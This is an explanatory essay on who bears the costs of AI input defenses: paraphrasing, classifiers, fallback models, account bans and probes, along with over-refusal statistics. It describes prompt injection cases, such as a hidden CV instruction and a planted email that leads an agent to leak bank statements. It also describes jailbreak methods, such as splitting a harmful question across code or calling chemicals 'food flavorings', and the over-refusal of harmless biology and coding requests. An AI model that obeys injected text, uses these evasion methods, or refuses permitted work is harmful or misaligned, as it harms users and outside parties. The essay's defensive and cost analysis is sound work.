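# Who Pays for Input Defenses in AI Systems

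## Input defenses and the people who can end up paying for them

An input defense is any step that rewrites, screens, reroutes or refuses a request to an AI model to prevent misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies run them on the models they offer to the public. Some target people who ask a model for help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Others target people who plant hostile text in a web page or an email, where somebody else's model will read it. All of these defenses have downsides, and some of those often fall on people other than the company that installs the defense.

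Input defenses can affect five parties. The lab trains a model and sells access to it. An API customer is a business or developer that pays to use the lab's model in its own software through an API, a channel that lets one program call another. The end user types requests into the lab's app or an API customer's product. The attacker wants to get prohibited help from the model or hijack it. An outside party neither buys nor uses the model but could suffer from its misuse. The roles can overlap, since an attacker may well be an end user with an ordinary paid account.

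### The path of a request

For example, a nursing student might upload her lecture notes to a study app built on an AI lab's model and ask how snake venom led to a drug for high blood pressure. The app sends the lab her question together with the notes and the app maker's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt).

The app maker can already step in before outside content reaches the model. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, describes a London startup that sells banks a control layer for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The startup's product screens outside content for hostile instructions. If one of the safety checks is down, the product blocks the request by default, so the user loses service too.

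The next defense can be paraphrasing, in which a system restates the request before the main model reads it. It targets jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks depend on exact wording, so restating them can make them fail. Microsoft offers a related commercial feature, Spotlighting, as an option. It leaves the user's question unchanged and re-encodes attached documents as base-64, a scheme that turns data into a long string of characters. The unusual format signals to the model that it should trust the documents less. It also makes them longer, which raises the customer's bill and can push a large file over the input limit. The model occasionally mentions the encoding to users who never asked about it.

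The next defense is the input filter, typically a classifier, which is a smaller automated system that sorts requests into prohibited and allowed. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They cover offensive hacking techniques, a large share of biology with both helpful and harmful uses, and a narrow set of tasks in AI development. The biology category includes toxicology, so the venom question could plausibly trigger a classifier. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so the student's lecture notes could trigger a block even if her question did not. Instead of blocking a request, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects, say, a likely attempt to write spam, which its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls "response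 steering".

If the request gets through, the model itself may still decline it, because labs train models to refuse some tasks. Developers can easily confuse such a refusal with a classifier block. Anthropic's API labels both "refusal", and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* directs developers to a separate field that identifies the classifier responsible.

Another classifier can check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists other places a company can monitor for problems, including the model's internal computations and its written-out reasoning.

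After blocking a request, some systems fall back to a less capable model instead of leaving the request unanswered. Anthropic's own apps do this by default and notify the user, and the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. API customers have to set up fallback themselves. Until the study app's developers do so, their software receives a response with the standard HTTP success code and a stop reason instead of the answer the student expected. Anthropic offers no fallback for some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

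The last defense is to block accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a developer guide covering GPT-5 and later models, an organization whose requests are repeatedly scored as high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organization. The app maker can give each end user a coded identifier so that OpenAI can block one person instead, though OpenAI cannot currently reverse such a block. Without identifiers, one reckless user of the study app could cause every other student to lose access.

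### Misuse and prompt injection

Most of these checks treat the user as the suspect. This suits misuse, where the user wants something harmful, but works poorly when the hostile text comes from elsewhere. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which a malicious user types the hostile instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which they arrive through an outside source such as a web page or email and the user may be an innocent victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by third parties. This narrower definition is useful because it keeps misuse and injection separate.

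A recruiter's screening tool might ask a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve it for interview. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to explain why prompt injection is hard to fix. A language model predicts the next token, or chunk of text, from all the text so far, and has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's data. Programmers can close a similar weakness in databases by forcing the database to treat outside input purely as data, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a complete fix.

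Attacks can do more harm when the AI system is an agent. OpenAI describes a user who asks an agent to deal with her overnight email, and a planted message that leads the agent to find her bank statements and send them to the attacker.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack, written as a dull office email about restructuring, that succeeded half the time in testing. In OpenAI's experience, filters that sort incoming text into hostile and ordinary do not usually catch attacks this well developed, because they have to spot a lie without the context. Marking text by its origin avoids that problem, since every outside document gets the marker, honest or not. Microsoft reports that Spotlighting, a marking method, cut the success rate of indirect injection from over 50% to below 2% in experiments on GPT-family models. Even with an effect this large,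 David C's caution applies, because marking makes an attack harder but leaves some risk in place.

Much of the remaining protection therefore limits what the agent can do, and some of it takes up the user's time. ChatGPT's agent pauses for confirmation before a purchase. OpenAI's browser has a "Watch Mode" that stops the agent on sensitive sites if the user leaves the tab, so someone who delegated a task in order to do something else has to watch the agent do it.

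The fair division of the burden probably differs between the two cases. When a lab's filter stops someone who wanted malware, that person has no fair complaint, but the honest users it also stops for the sake of outsiders do. A defense against prompt injection protects the user herself, so she has a reason to accept some delay and some clicking. But she cannot see the hidden text, and in a business product she did not choose which tools the agent could reach. David C wants organizations to manage the remaining risk through careful design, building and operation, which suggests that responsibility falls on the companies behind the product. Mick McNeil, who runs the startup in Constantin's article, holds that banks stay accountable when their agents fail. That position is convenient for a vendor, though he also admits, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection."

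The two problems also interact. Anthropic's misuse checks cover everything the model reads, so a stranger's web page can get an innocent user's request blocked. An attacker could in principle do this on purpose, and the document attacks Microsoft screens for already include commands that make a model unusable.

### Errors and costs

A false positive is a harmless request that a defense blocks or reroutes. In June 2026, a writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a weaker model, as he recounts in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A false negative is a harmful request that a defense lets through, such as when a weapon maker asks how to grow a pathogen and phrases the question as vaccine research.

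That disguise works because some people make the same kind of request for honest reasons. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples. It also explains the safety margin, a band of very probably harmless requests that the lab blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. Widening the margin reduces false negatives but adds false positives. A better classifier can lessen this tradeoff, and Anthropic later retrained its own to let more harmless questions through.

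At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In effect, biologists went without most of the model's help in their field so that programmers, lawyers and everybody else could use it sooner.

Blocked work is only one form the costs take. The others are:

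- Computing. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its classifiers had to process trillions of tokens.
- Delay. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks on a user it suspects, and suggests that developers add a loading spinner.
- Worse answers, when a weaker model takes over or a rewording step loses something the user meant.
- Staff time. Engineers tune the filters, developers write code to handle refusals, and somebody has to look at the flagged cases.
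- Privacy. Attackers can spread a job over many sessions and accounts, so a lab that wants to catch them has to keep records. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 for this reason, and many businesses in regulated industries found that hard to accept, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.
- Remaining harm, from whatever the defenses miss. Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made progress against attempts to bypass safeguards, but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

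### Who gets the bill and who bears the cost

The incidence of a cost is who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who is billed first. A sales tax is the standard example. Suppose a government charges shops a $1 tax on each pack of butter they sell. If a shop raises its price by the full dollar, the shopper bears the entire tax, as a Mercatus Center paper points out. Tax Foundation's *Tax Incidence* distinguishes the legal duty to pay a tax from the economic loss, which can also fall on workers through lower wages or on shareholders through lower returns.

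Benzarti (2024), in *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, sets out the textbook model of how the loss divides:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{\varepsilon_D}{\varepsilon_S - \varepsilon_D}$$

Here *p* is the price the seller keeps and *t* is the tax. The elasticities of demand (ε_D) and supply (ε_S) are the percentage changes in the quantities bought and sold when the price rises by 1%. If a 1% rise cuts butter purchases by 0.5% and raises supply by 1.5%, the formula gives −0.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or −0.25. For each dollar of tax per pack, the seller therefore keeps 25 cents less and the buyer pays 75 cents more. The side whose quantity responds less to price bears more of the tax, regardless of which side sends the money to the government.

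A lab that spends more on classifiers may raise its API price, and a study app that uses the API may then raise its subscription price. The app maker will have to absorb more of the increase if students can easily switch apps, and the lab will have to absorb more of its classifier costs if the app maker can easily switch labs.

Real markets don't always follow the model. The studies that Benzarti reviews suggest that buyers bear most of a rise in value-added tax, while firms keep most of the benefit of a cut. Who formally pays the tax can also matter, for instance when buyers do not notice it. If AI prices behave similarly, which is a guess by analogy, customers would pay for a new defense and see little of the saving when it later became cheaper. Some losses never appear in a price. The student who loses an answer because of a defense bears that loss, and can pass it back to the suppliers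 only by complaining or cancelling.

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it and get no compensation. In *Externalities*, Helbling (2017) gives the example of a polluter that weighs its own costs and profits but ignores other people's medical bills. A developer who switches off a filter to save money imposes a similar cost if a scammer then uses the product to rob a pensioner who has never heard of it. Excessive blocking can also harm outsiders. If a filter delays a drug project, future patients bear some of the loss.

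The table below shows where each cost lands first, before prices or cancellations move it along.

| Defense | Lab | API customer | End user | Attacker | Outside party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Computing for the extra step | Larger bill if the text grows longer | Delay; answers that miss the point | Loss of carefully crafted wording | Harm from attacks that survive rewording |
| Input filter | Computing; staff to tune it | Code and support for blocked requests | Delay; blocked work; loss of privacy if the lab keeps records | Time spent on disguising requests | Harm from requests it misses |
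| Training to refuse | Training and testing | A product that declines some legitimate tasks | Refusals of harmless requests | Time spent on finding a jailbreak | Harm from successful jailbreaks |
| Classifier on the answer | Computing on the model's output | Handling of incomplete answers | Answers that stop partway | Loss of the answer after the effort of asking | Harm from answers it misses |
| Fallback | Capacity on a second model | Setup work | A weaker answer | Weaker help | Harm that the weaker model still makes possible |
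| Account suspension | Investigators' time; lost sales | Possible loss of access for the whole organization | Loss of access, sometimes by mistake | The trouble of opening a new account | Harm done before the suspension |

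## What it costs to run paraphrasing, filters and classifiers

The computing cost of an input defense depends mainly on how much extra text a model has to read or write for each request. Writing costs more because a model produces its answer one token at a time, whereas it can read a whole prompt at once. Labs also charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. A defense that reads a request and returns a verdict therefore costs far less than one that rewrites the request.

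### Paraphrasing

A paraphrasing defense uses a helper model to reword each request, which adds a model call every time. Researchers tried it early on against attacks that use a computer search to find a near-gibberish string that makes a model comply with a harmful request. These strings are especially sensitive to changes in wording.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested paraphrasing on three small open models, using GPT-3.5 to reword the prompts. On Vicuna-7B, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without the attack string. On Alpaca-7B, the rate only fell from 96% to 88%, because paraphrasing doesn't stop a model from complying with ordinary harmful requests, and Alpaca complied with 95% of those.

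Paraphrasing prompts with GPT-3.5 made answers to harmless requests worse. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. Sometimes GPT-3.5 answered the question instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. A user who got that reply could not have known that a defense had caused it.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but later tests disagree about whether paraphrasing still reduces quality. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 94.4% to 78.4% and raised its refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 33.2%. By contrast, *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that paraphrasing reduced task failures in tests of prompt injection. Haiku failed 5 tasks instead of 10, a Llama model 23 instead of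 45, and Gemini 39 instead of 50, and none of the remaining failures was a refusal. Most of the Llama model's failures without a defense had been refusals, so rewording may have removed phrases that triggered them, though that is a guess. A developer would have to measure any loss of quality on its own product.

Paraphrasing now looks like a weaker defense than it first did. Jain and colleagues already showed that an attacker who knows the helper model can write a string that the helper copies faithfully into its paraphrase. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested paraphrasing against planted documents containing a fragment tuned to make a search tool pick them for a particular question. Rewording the question typically weakened the attack by less than 10%. When the attacker tuned the fragment on several paraphrases, the attack worked at least as well as before.

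Long requests are also a problem for paraphrasing. Jain and colleagues capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, and *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) used a cap of 256, but real requests can be much longer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat app and found an average of about 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The helper would have to write about 32 times as much text as the answer to paraphrase all of that input at roughly its original length, and the user would have to wait for it to finish before the main model could start. The helper can also fail, and in the setup used in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, an error or an empty paraphrase led to an automatic refusal.

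### Running several copies of a prompt

SmoothLLM, another defense from 2023, relies on the same fragility of attack strings. It makes several copies of the prompt, corrupts some of the characters in each, and has the main model answer every copy. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers look like successful jailbreaks, and returns one that agrees with the majority. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* ran it with six copies and 10% of the characters replaced, so the main model had to generate six answers for each one returned.

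If an answer normally costs 1 cent to produce, SmoothLLM with six copies costs 6 cents, an overhead of 500%. The copies can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow sixfold. But SmoothLLM can't take the vote until it has the answers, so the user can't watch the text appear as the model writes it. She also gets an answer to a misspelled version of her question.

Extra calls matter more when the model is an agent. Mia and colleagues point out that the overhead can recur during planning, tool use, verification and communication between agents. If an agent calls its model 40 times to finish a task and each call needs a quarter-second check, the checks add 10 seconds when they run one after another. With SmoothLLM, the same task would need 240 generations instead of 40.

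### Checking cheaply first

Jain and colleagues thought paraphrasing was most realistic when used only on suspicious requests. They had also tested a filter that could find these with little computation. It measures perplexity, or how hard the text is for a language model to predict, which is high for gibberish. The filter caught essentially all of the standard attack strings, but it also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. That is far too many to refuse outright, though sending them to a second defense is more tolerable.

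This is a two-stage system, or cascade. Every request gets a cheap check costing *c*₁, and a share *f* goes on to an expensive check costing *c*₂. The expected added cost per request is:

$$c_1 + f \cdot c_2$$

Suppose the cheap check costs *c*₁ = 0.01 cents per request, the expensive one costs *c*₂ = 0.2 cents, and a fraction *f* = 5% of requests go on to the second stage. The average cost is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02 cents per request, or $200 for a million requests. Running the expensive check on everything would cost $2,000. If the cheap check is oversensitive and sends half of all requests to the second stage, the bill rises to $1,100. The cascade saves money as long as *f* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, which is 95% in this example.

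The formula leaves out the harm from attacks that the cheap check misses, which never reach the expensive check. If the cheap check flags 90% of harmful requests and the expensive check catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested a defense against attacks that disguise harmful requests as computer code or formal logic. They attached an unrelated picture to the requests, which triggered an existing safety check that runs only on requests with images, and many of the attacks then failed. But when every request got a picture, the models also refused between 20% and 79% of harmless requests, depending on the model. When a small detector added the picture only to requests that looked encoded, refusals of harmless requests returned to normal. The detector recognized nearly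 all the requests disguised as code but only 12% to 16% of those disguised as logic. On GPT-4o mini, the logic attack succeeded 53% of the time with the detector, compared with 4% when every request got a picture.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and prohibited content. A model used the rules to write thousands of example requests and answers. Anthropic made more by translating these, rewording them and recasting them as known jailbreaks, then trained smaller models on the results.

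The system had two classifiers. One classified the request. The other scored the answer at every token and stopped it once the score passed a threshold. Scoring the answer as it is written lets the user start reading before the model finishes. The classifier can stop an answer too late, but Sharma and colleagues found that harmful content had already appeared in only 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

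In the main test in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adding classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts concerned chemical weapons, and human attackers can adapt, unlike a fixed set of prompts. In a public challenge in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of serving Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues estimated the baseline cost from Anthropic's API prices and their sample of real exchanges. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Requests were so much longer than answers that about 97% of the text the classifiers read was input. An app that attaches long documents to every question therefore causes much more screening work than one that sends short questions.

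The input classifier seems to provide most of the protection. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from human attackers against an earlier prototype. With safety training alone, about 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding an input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

### The 2026 system

Attackers eventually found ways to exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. They could scatter a harmful question across the functions of a program, or tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. An output classifier that never receives the request can't detect that substitution.

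In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the older pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, partly because a larger model read the answers. They then added a smaller classifier as a first stage.

The final design replaces that small classifier with an activation probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Because the main model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter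 classifier.

The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got substantial answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

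| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The savings fit the cascade formula. If the larger classifier costs 1, the cascade with the small classifier costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, because the small classifier cost about a third as much and passed on 10% of traffic. The cascade with the probe costs about 0.055, because the probe costs close to zero and passes on 5.5%. That is about an eighth of the cost of the first cascade, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. Cascades do not explain the whole improvement over the exchange classifier, because updating the larger classifier and its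 software had already cut costs threefold.

There is less evidence on security. The new system looks clearly better than the older pair, but the difference between one discovery and two is too small to rank it against the exchange classifier. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody had found one for the probe-based system when Anthropic published its results.

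### What the percentages are relative to

The 3.5 in the table means that the new classifiers cost 3.5% as much as the older pair, a reduction of about 29-fold. It does not mean that classifiers add 3.5% to the cost of running Claude. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold reduction, but that compares the new system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, which is the figure to compare with 23.7%. The 1% is plausible, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. But the two percentages concern different models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computing. The drop from 23.7% to 1% therefore partly reflects the choice of model.

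Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that classifiers were close to 5% of total inference costs (the costs of running a model) for some models. His figure and the 1% could both be right if he had cheaper models or older classifiers in mind.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. If that total includes the safety work, safety reasoning added up to about 19% to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI's tool, Safety Reasoner, generates a lot of text as it works out how a written policy applies. To limit the compute this takes, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should check. It also runs some checks asynchronously, so users don't have to wait for the result but may see part of an answer that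 OpenAI later blocks.

Google DeepMind has reached similar conclusions about probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model could double serving costs. Their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In their cascade, the probe decides the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and passes the rest to Flash. One version made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. By the formula, Flash would have judged only about 2% of requests, if those were of average length.

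Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so the team designed new types. Even the improved probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

### Buying or hosting a filter

API customers often want their own filters. The maker of a children's study app, for instance, may want to block topics that the lab allows. Probes are the cheapest kind of check, but only whoever runs the main model can use them on a closed model, because the lab doesn't share the activations. The app maker has to pay for a second model to read the same text.

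The market price of filters has fallen. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced that from December 1, 2024, Amazon would charge $0.15 per 1,000 text units for content filters, a cut of 80%, and the same for its denied-topics filter, a cut of 85%. The old prices were therefore about $0.75 and $1.00. A text unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so the bill for running both filters on a million short questions would have fallen from about $1,750 to $300.

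OpenAI also lets anyone download gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models based on the same approach as Safety Reasoner. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists the smaller one at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens (*OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*). The model has to read the developer's policy along with each question and then write out its reasoning, so each check uses many more tokens than the question alone. With a policy of 1,000 tokens, a question of 250 and reasoning of 300, a thousand checks cost about $0.18. One of Amazon's filters would cost $0.15 for the same thousand questions, assuming roughly four characters per token.

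The open model is much cheaper for long texts. If each request contains 5,000 tokens, a thousand checks cost about $0.54 with the open model and $3.00 with one Amazon filter. These sums cover only the price of the checks, and the two may differ in accuracy.

A developer can also host the smaller open model itself. TechInformed reports that it fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. If such a card rents for $0.50 an hour, it costs $360 a month, which would buy about two million of the short checks at OpenRouter's price. Hosting would therefore save money only for an app that runs more checks than that each month, and only if one card can handle the load. Some developers might still do it for privacy, since users' messages then stay on machines that the developer controls.

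### Fixed costs

The costs described so far grow with the number of requests, but others are about the same whether a company serves a thousand users or a hundred million.

To test its defenses, Anthropic paid $95,000 to people who attacked its first prototype and another $55,000 in prizes for the public challenge. This $150,000 total comes to 0.015 cents per request over a billion requests, but 15 cents per request over a million, which could easily exceed the price of the answer. Later rounds offered up to $35,000 for a single successful report.

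Salaries probably cost far more than prizes. The 2025 paper has forty-three authors, although many probably worked on it only part of the time. Some of the work is ordinary engineering. During the first bounty program, a software error outside the classifier let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that companies need end-to-end testing of the whole system and regular attacks by humans, because automated tests alone can mislead.

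Training data is expensive too. OpenAI says that conventional classifiers need thousands of examples labeled by hand as safe or unsafe, and must be retrained whenever the policy changes. A model that reads the policy directly avoids much of this work. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than such a model, so a company that can afford the data can get a better filter. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold.

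All this favors large labs. Sharing safety tools can narrow the gap, and gpt-oss-safeguard gives small companies a filter they could not have built themselves. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed to build common safety tools for smaller platforms. But small companies still have to write the policy, test the filter on real traffic and deal with its mistakes.

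### Does cheaper computing settle who pays?

Anthropic has described in two ways who pays for screening. It wrote that the 23.7% overhead made its models "more expensive to use", which suggests that customers bore the cost, while Amodei wrote that classifiers cut into the company's margins, which suggests that its owners did. Both may have borne part of it. If screening adds only 1% to the cost of an answer, it matters little which of them pays for the computing.

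The lab pays for the computing that classifiers use, but users lose time when classifiers block harmless requests. Suppose a lab serves a million requests at 1 cent each, or $10,000 in all. Classifiers with a 23.7% overhead add $2,370, and newer ones with a 1% overhead add $100. At their reported refusal rate of 0.05%, the newer classifiers would block 500 requests. If 400 of those are harmless and each block takes 15 minutes of a user's time, users lose 100 hours. The lab saves $2,270 on computing with the newer classifiers, but none of that goes to the users who lost time.

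Making a classifier cheaper to run doesn't reduce the harm from the attacks it misses. If it misses one attack in 23, it will still miss one in 23 when it costs a twentieth as much. People outside the transaction are safer only if the lab uses the savings to catch more attacks, or if more companies start screening because it is cheaper.

Cheap computing gives labs more choice about who bears the burden of false alarms. In a system with only one stage, a false alarm denies the user an answer. In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check, so a lab can spare its users by paying for a more careful look before it refuses. OpenAI describes doing something like this at launches, when it applies strict policies but uses a lot of computing to apply them carefully. As checks get cheaper, this becomes easier to afford, but a lab can also keep the savings and refuse as many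 harmless requests as before.

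## The cost of blocking harmless requests

Over-refusal is a pattern of declining harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running program. A model that has learned to refuse questions about killing may refuse this one too. A false positive like this counts as over-refusal only when the model makes such mistakes repeatedly on the same topic or kind of work.

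How much a user loses when a harmless request is blocked depends on what she gets instead of the answer. If the model refuses outright, she gets nothing, but she knows it and can rephrase the question or try another company's model. If the system visibly falls back to a weaker model, she gets that model's answer and a notice of the switch. The loss can be trivial when the question is simple. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026, can explain well what a protein is. A research biologist loses more. Anthropic had its scientists compare molecular biology hypotheses from Opus-class models with those from Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Without knowing which model wrote each hypothesis, the scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 about 80% of the time.

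A hidden loss of quality is harder to deal with, because the user has no reason to look elsewhere. It can be accidental, as when a paraphrase drops part of a question, or intended by the lab. There is also a middle ground in which the model answers but leaves things out. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorted replies to biology research prompts into full answers, partial answers with caveats, replies to a different or narrower task, direct refusals, and replies with no usable content. On harmless prompts, the models refused 20% of the time and gave only partial answers about 18% of the time. Counting only refusals would miss nearly half of the cases in which the user didn't get a full answer.

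OpenAI moved toward partial answers with GPT-5 in 2025, when it introduced "safe-completions", which trains the model to judge whether its answer is safe instead of sorting users into good and bad. The model then gives as much help as the policy allows. OpenAI reported that this made the model substantially more helpful than one trained to refuse, so users probably gained. But refusal rates became less informative, because some answers that look complete now leave out harmless help.

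Some users also stop asking. A virologist who has had five refusals in a week may not bother with a sixth request, and the AI lab's records will then show fewer blocks.

### Most of what a filter blocks is harmless

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. If ten in a million requests are malicious, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% blocks about 500 harmless requests, and one with a rate of 0.38% blocks about 3,800. Anthropic's two generations of classifiers refused requests in real traffic at these rates. The rates include correct refusals, but with only ten malicious requests in a million, the difference is tiny.

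Let π be the share of requests that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The malicious share of everything the filter blocks is:

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If the filter catches nine of the ten malicious requests, 1.8% of the requests it blocks are malicious at the lower false positive rate and 0.24% at the higher one. The filter therefore blocks about 56 harmless requests for each malicious one at the lower rate, and about 420 at the higher rate. Catching the tenth malicious request would raise the 1.8% to only 2.0%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%.

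A filter like this can still be worth having. If each wrongful block wastes $10 of somebody's time, 500 of them cost $5,000. The filter then does more good than harm only if the nine malicious requests it stops would have caused more than about $560 of harm each, on average. With 3,800 wrongful blocks, the figure is about $4,200. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster has an expected harm of $10,000, which exceeds both figures, while a request for help with a spam email probably falls below both.

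But this adds up different people's gains and losses. The 500 users lose the time, outside parties get most of the safety, and nobody compensates the users.

### Requests, sessions and professions

Labs report these rates in different units, which can make the same filter look strict or lenient. Anthropic gave its classifier rates per request, but for Fable 5 it said that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests. If a filter blocks a share *p* of requests at random, the chance of at least one block in a session of *n* requests is:

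$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each request has a 0.05% chance of being blocked, a session of 20 requests has a 1% chance of at least one block, and a session of 100 has a 4.9% chance. Blocks in 5% of sessions could therefore mean the same rate per request as Anthropic's newer classifiers if sessions have about 100 requests, or a rate about ten times higher if a typical session has ten. Real blocks also bunch together because people tend to stay on one topic, so the same number of blocks affects fewer sessions.

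An average over all users also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks are distributed. Imagine a thousand users who each send 100 requests a week. A 0.05% block rate produces 50 blocks a week, or one for every 20 users. Suppose ten of the users are biologists and they get 40 of the blocks. Each biologist then has an average of four requests blocked every week, which is 80 times the overall rate, while only about one in a hundred of the other users sees a block.

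Fable 5's launch was a more extreme example of this. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, but almost every biology question caused one. A biologist deciding whether to subscribe needed to know the rate for biology questions, not the overall rate.

For people who build automated research tools, the useful measure is the share of jobs that fail because of a refusal. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step stops the whole job. If a job needs ten model calls and the model refuses 3.8% of calls at random, about a third of jobs will fail. If it refuses 33% of calls, about 98% of jobs will fail. They also describe an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every task in a set of protein-design jobs.

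### Anthropic's rates from 2025 to 2026

Sharma and colleagues' 2025 classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.05% in a December 2025 shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the classifiers ran on real requests without blocking any.

Part of the apparent improvement, a factor of nearly eight, comes from where Anthropic set the thresholds. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system cut refusals by about a third from that level. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, though attackers found more ways through them. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the activation probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. A small part of the reduction in computing may therefore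 have come from a change that flags more of scientists' harmless requests.

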